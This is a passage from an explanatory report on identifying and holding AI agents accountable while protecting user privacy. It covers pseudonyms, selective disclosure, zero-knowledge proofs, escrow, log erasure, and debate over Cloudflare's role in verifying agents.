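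*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls what is known about an agent in one domain its partial identity. Its total identity is the union of these parts:

identity(X) = ⋃ {(d, partial identity of X in d)}, for every domain d where X operates

A shared identifier makes it easy to assemble the union from its parts.

Detailed logs create another privacy problem. To settle the dispute over the four nights, an investigator wants Alice's full request, the pages copy 31 read and the approvals she gave. Those records may also reveal her calendar, her health needs and her colleagues' names. An agent's memory can hold personal data too. *Re* (astral100, 2026), a response to NIST whose main author is an autonomous agent, observes that people who talk to an agent may not have meant to contribute to its permanent memory. For example, copy 31's memory could include details about the hotel's receptionist without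 the receptionist knowing.

Trusted Agent Delegation tries to limit the first problem by letting a website ask for more identification only when the risk is higher.

| Tier | What the website receives | What it can do about abuse | What it can link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Act against the agent as a whole | Nothing, from an identifier |
| Session | An identifier for one agent instance's session | Stop that session | Requests within the session |
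| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Stop one user across sessions | Alice's visits over time |
| Unique | A third-party identifier that persists everywhere | Hold one person to account for a high-risk action | Her activity on every site that requires it |

Cloudflare's customers can already try something like the account tier, using a hashed user ID to block one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. World ID, Tools for Humanity's own credential, is one candidate for the unique tier, so the company would benefit if websites often asked for that tier.

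### Hiding Alice's name, and finding it again

The simplest remedy is a different pseudonym for each service. The airline would know Alice's agent as "k4" and the hotel as "m9", and only her employer would have the list that connects them. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) includes such identifiers among the features of a digital identity wallet. An investigator who started from the hotel's log would need the employer's list to find the flight, and the employer might have deleted it. Pseudonyms help less when both companies have Alice's card number and passport name. They protect her better on a price-comparison site, which needs neither.

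Selective disclosure lets an agent show only part of a credential. The issuer adds a random number to each field, hashes the results and signs the list of hashes. Alice's agent can then reveal her spending limit and its random number while withholding her job title. The hotel recomputes that one hash and checks the issuer's signature. If the agent withheld the limit instead, the hotel's records wouldn't show whether the order exceeded it, and an investigator would have to get the full credential from Alice or her employer. Two websites that receive the same signature could also link the agent's visits, so the agent needs a fresh credential for each website.

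A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard example, from *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), is proving that you are over 18 without showing your date of birth. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes a proof that a particular agent's request satisfies a policy in its current context, and offers a prototype as evidence that this is feasible. Alice's agent could use such a proof to show that a room at 180 euros was within her limit, without telling the hotel that the limit was 200. But if someone had entered the wrong limit, the proof would still be valid, and an investigator would need to see the private policy to find the mistake.

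Rescorla and Barnes go further by hiding which agent is asking. (They call the organisation that vouches for agents an "Anchor", which has nothing to do with responsibility anchors.)

1. The travel company registers with a vouching organisation, which checks that it meets a policy and gives it a signed endorsement.
2. When the booking agent visits a new website, it proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid endorsement.
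3. The proof includes a code tied to that website and the current time window. If the agent uses the same endorsement there again within the window, the code repeats and the website can refuse.
4. The website gives the agent an anonymous credential that permits a certain number of requests.

The website can enforce the limit, but it can't use this system to audit an agent, put it on a blocklist or link its visits. The hotel could show that a vouched-for agent had ordered four nights, but not that the agent belonged to the travel company. The organisation that vouched for the agent couldn't identify it from the proof either. An investigator would have to rely on the payment, the network address or the order itself. The draft is early, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not had significant security analysis.

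A website can still penalise an agent it can't identify. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* describes tokens that a website normally refunds after use but can revoke by refusing the refund. This would stop an agent that overloaded the hotel's website, but it wouldn't help Alice recover 960 euros.

Escrow would let an investigator identify the operator behind a pseudonymous order. The booking agent's order would carry a pseudonym and an encrypted copy of the operator's name that only an independent escrow holder could decrypt. After a complaint, the investigator would show the holder the disputed order, and the holder would decrypt only the name on that order. Someone would have to check beforehand that the encrypted name was genuine. The key could also be split between two organisations so that neither could decrypt names by itself.

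The investigator would lose time and find it harder to spot a pattern. If one operator overcharged ten hotel guests by small amounts, each order might carry a different pseudonym, and each complaint might seem too minor to justify opening the escrow. The escrow holder would also become an obvious target for hackers and for governments that wanted the names.

Cloudflare says designers must choose two of "decentralized, anonymous, accountable". It says no widely deployed system makes the same party anonymous and accountable, and that doing so would probably require rules and someone to enforce them. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) argues for replacing permanent identifiers with unlinkable ones, but concedes that people have used anonymity tools to distribute child abuse material and move illegal money. Anonymity seems a reasonable default when Alice's agent is only comparing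 prices, but if the agent places a non-refundable order, someone needs to be able to recover the name behind it.

### Erasing an entry from a permanent log

After the dispute, Alice asks the travel company to delete her data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances, although a company can keep data it needs for a legal duty or claim. But if the company deletes Alice's entry from its hash-chained log, an auditor will see the same break that tampering would cause.

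The company can reduce the conflict by keeping the content outside the chain.

1. It stores Alice's order in an ordinary database with a long random number.
2. It hashes the order and the random number together, and puts only this fingerprint in the chain.
3. When Alice asks for erasure, it deletes the order and the random number but leaves the fingerprint.

The rest of the chain can still be verified because the later hashes depend on the fingerprint, not the deleted text. SpruceID similarly recommends storing fingerprints on a blockchain and keeping sensitive data elsewhere.

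The random number prevents people from guessing the order. Without it, someone who knew Alice had booked that hotel could try every combination of 365 arrival dates, 14 lengths of stay and 1,000 prices. That is about 5.1 million possibilities, which an ordinary laptop could hash in seconds.

This doesn't remove the conflict. The fingerprint may still count as personal data if someone can link it to Alice, for instance because the employer kept a copy of the order and its random number. Deleting the travel company's copy also leaves the hotel's records and perhaps copy 31's memory untouched.

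Erasure also makes investigations harder. The chain would show that an entry had existed, but not that it was for four nights. Alice could still prove its contents if she had saved the order and the random number. Otherwise, her erasure request might destroy evidence that would help the next customer whose stay doubled in length. The company should settle any open claims before it deletes the content, but it shouldn't treat every possible future dispute as a reason to keep everything.

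### Who decides which agents count as verified?

Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the web, so its decision about an agent can affect many websites at once. To become verified, an agent must identify itself honestly and not abuse its access, and its operator must submit a form for Cloudflare to review. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, operators can see that an application was rejected but must contact support to find out why. Cloudflare can also remove a service that has unpatched vulnerabilities or whose traffic doesn't match its stated purpose.

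Default settings add to this influence. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked agents by default from pages with advertisements on newly added websites, as it announced in *내 사이트, 내 규칙* ("My Site, My Rules"). Owners can change the setting, but many probably won't.

The EFF, an American digital-rights group, objects that journalists, researchers, archivists and comparison-shopping tools depend on automated access to public pages. At a meeting recorded by the IETF (2025), Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer watchdog that wants to see the prices shown to anonymous shoppers. If its bot had to identify itself, a hotel could show it special prices. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, who co-wrote the signing protocol, replied that its supporters also wanted fair access for bots.

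Website owners have a strong reply to the EFF's objection to identification requirements. A commenter on *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, an EFF article republished by Techdirt, complained that automated tools were crushing small websites and asked for a better solution. The EFF's objection is most persuasive when identification is required merely to read a page at a modest rate, and less persuasive when an agent tries to spend a user's money.

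These controls could also shut out small developers. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but objects that the scheme lets Cloudflare both decide which agents to approve and control their access to websites, which also protects its business. Nemethi's own group is applying to run the .agent internet domain. Cloudflare chose ChatGPT Agent and three other products for its first group of signed agents. A rejection would hurt a developer with fifty users more than it would hurt OpenAI, because websites won't recognise the small developer's name and make an exception.

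Anonymous credentials might not spread this power more widely. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Mozilla Firefox and Shopify among the participants, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*. Websites with good evidence that a visitor is a person would issue anonymous tokens that other websites could accept. Mozilla (2026) presents PACT as an answer to the block pages and registration walls that people meet when they browse privately. But rud.is (2026), a critical blog, argues that most of the companies involved would profit from having only a few issuers.

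Technical factors also favour having few issuers. Cloudflare acknowledges that new issuers struggle to emerge in the anonymous token system it already uses, because websites can't report whether an issuer's tokens were reliable. Rescorla and Barnes add that bots want a small number of credentials that nearly every website accepts, which is easiest to arrange when few organisations do the vouching. Alice could therefore gain privacy from the hotel but depend more on a handful of large companies.

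Cloudflare argues that no single gatekeeper should control participation and that websites should choose which issuers to trust. Its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes an open registry format that would let any website find and check agents' keys. The company also warns that if visitors can prove facts about themselves, websites could start demanding that proof. Its proposed test is whether anyone can build their own device and browser and still reach the web. These commitments are sensible, but they don't give a rejected developer a reason or an independent appeal.

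### Two proposals for doing without a gatekeeper

In its response, astral100 asks NIST to reconsider leaving untrusted external agents for later. It points to more than 40 autonomous agents on the open network behind Bluesky, a social media service. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, so no single company can take it away.

The response describes a way to link such an agent to its operator: the agent publishes a record naming the operator, and the operator publishes a matching one. Others trust the link only if both records exist, and either party can end it by deleting its own. Requiring both records stops an agent from falsely claiming to belong to the travel company, but a fraudster can still create both accounts and use one to confirm the other. Independent services can also label accounts, and users choose which labels to follow. The network makes agents' posts and other actions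 public and hard to alter unnoticed, which is much more suitable for social media than for Alice's travel plans.

SpruceID, which sells identity software, wants each agent to have a lasting identity, separate short-lived permissions for each task, and a delegation chain that ends with a legally responsible person or organisation. It recommends that NIST demonstrate this across many external organisations. For example, a hotel could check an agent's credentials without asking the issuer each time, so the issuer wouldn't learn where the guest was staying.

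Under either proposal, the hotel still has to decide which issuers' labels or credentials to trust. A large chain could compare issuers and write its own policy, but a small guesthouse would probably accept whatever list its website provider supplied.
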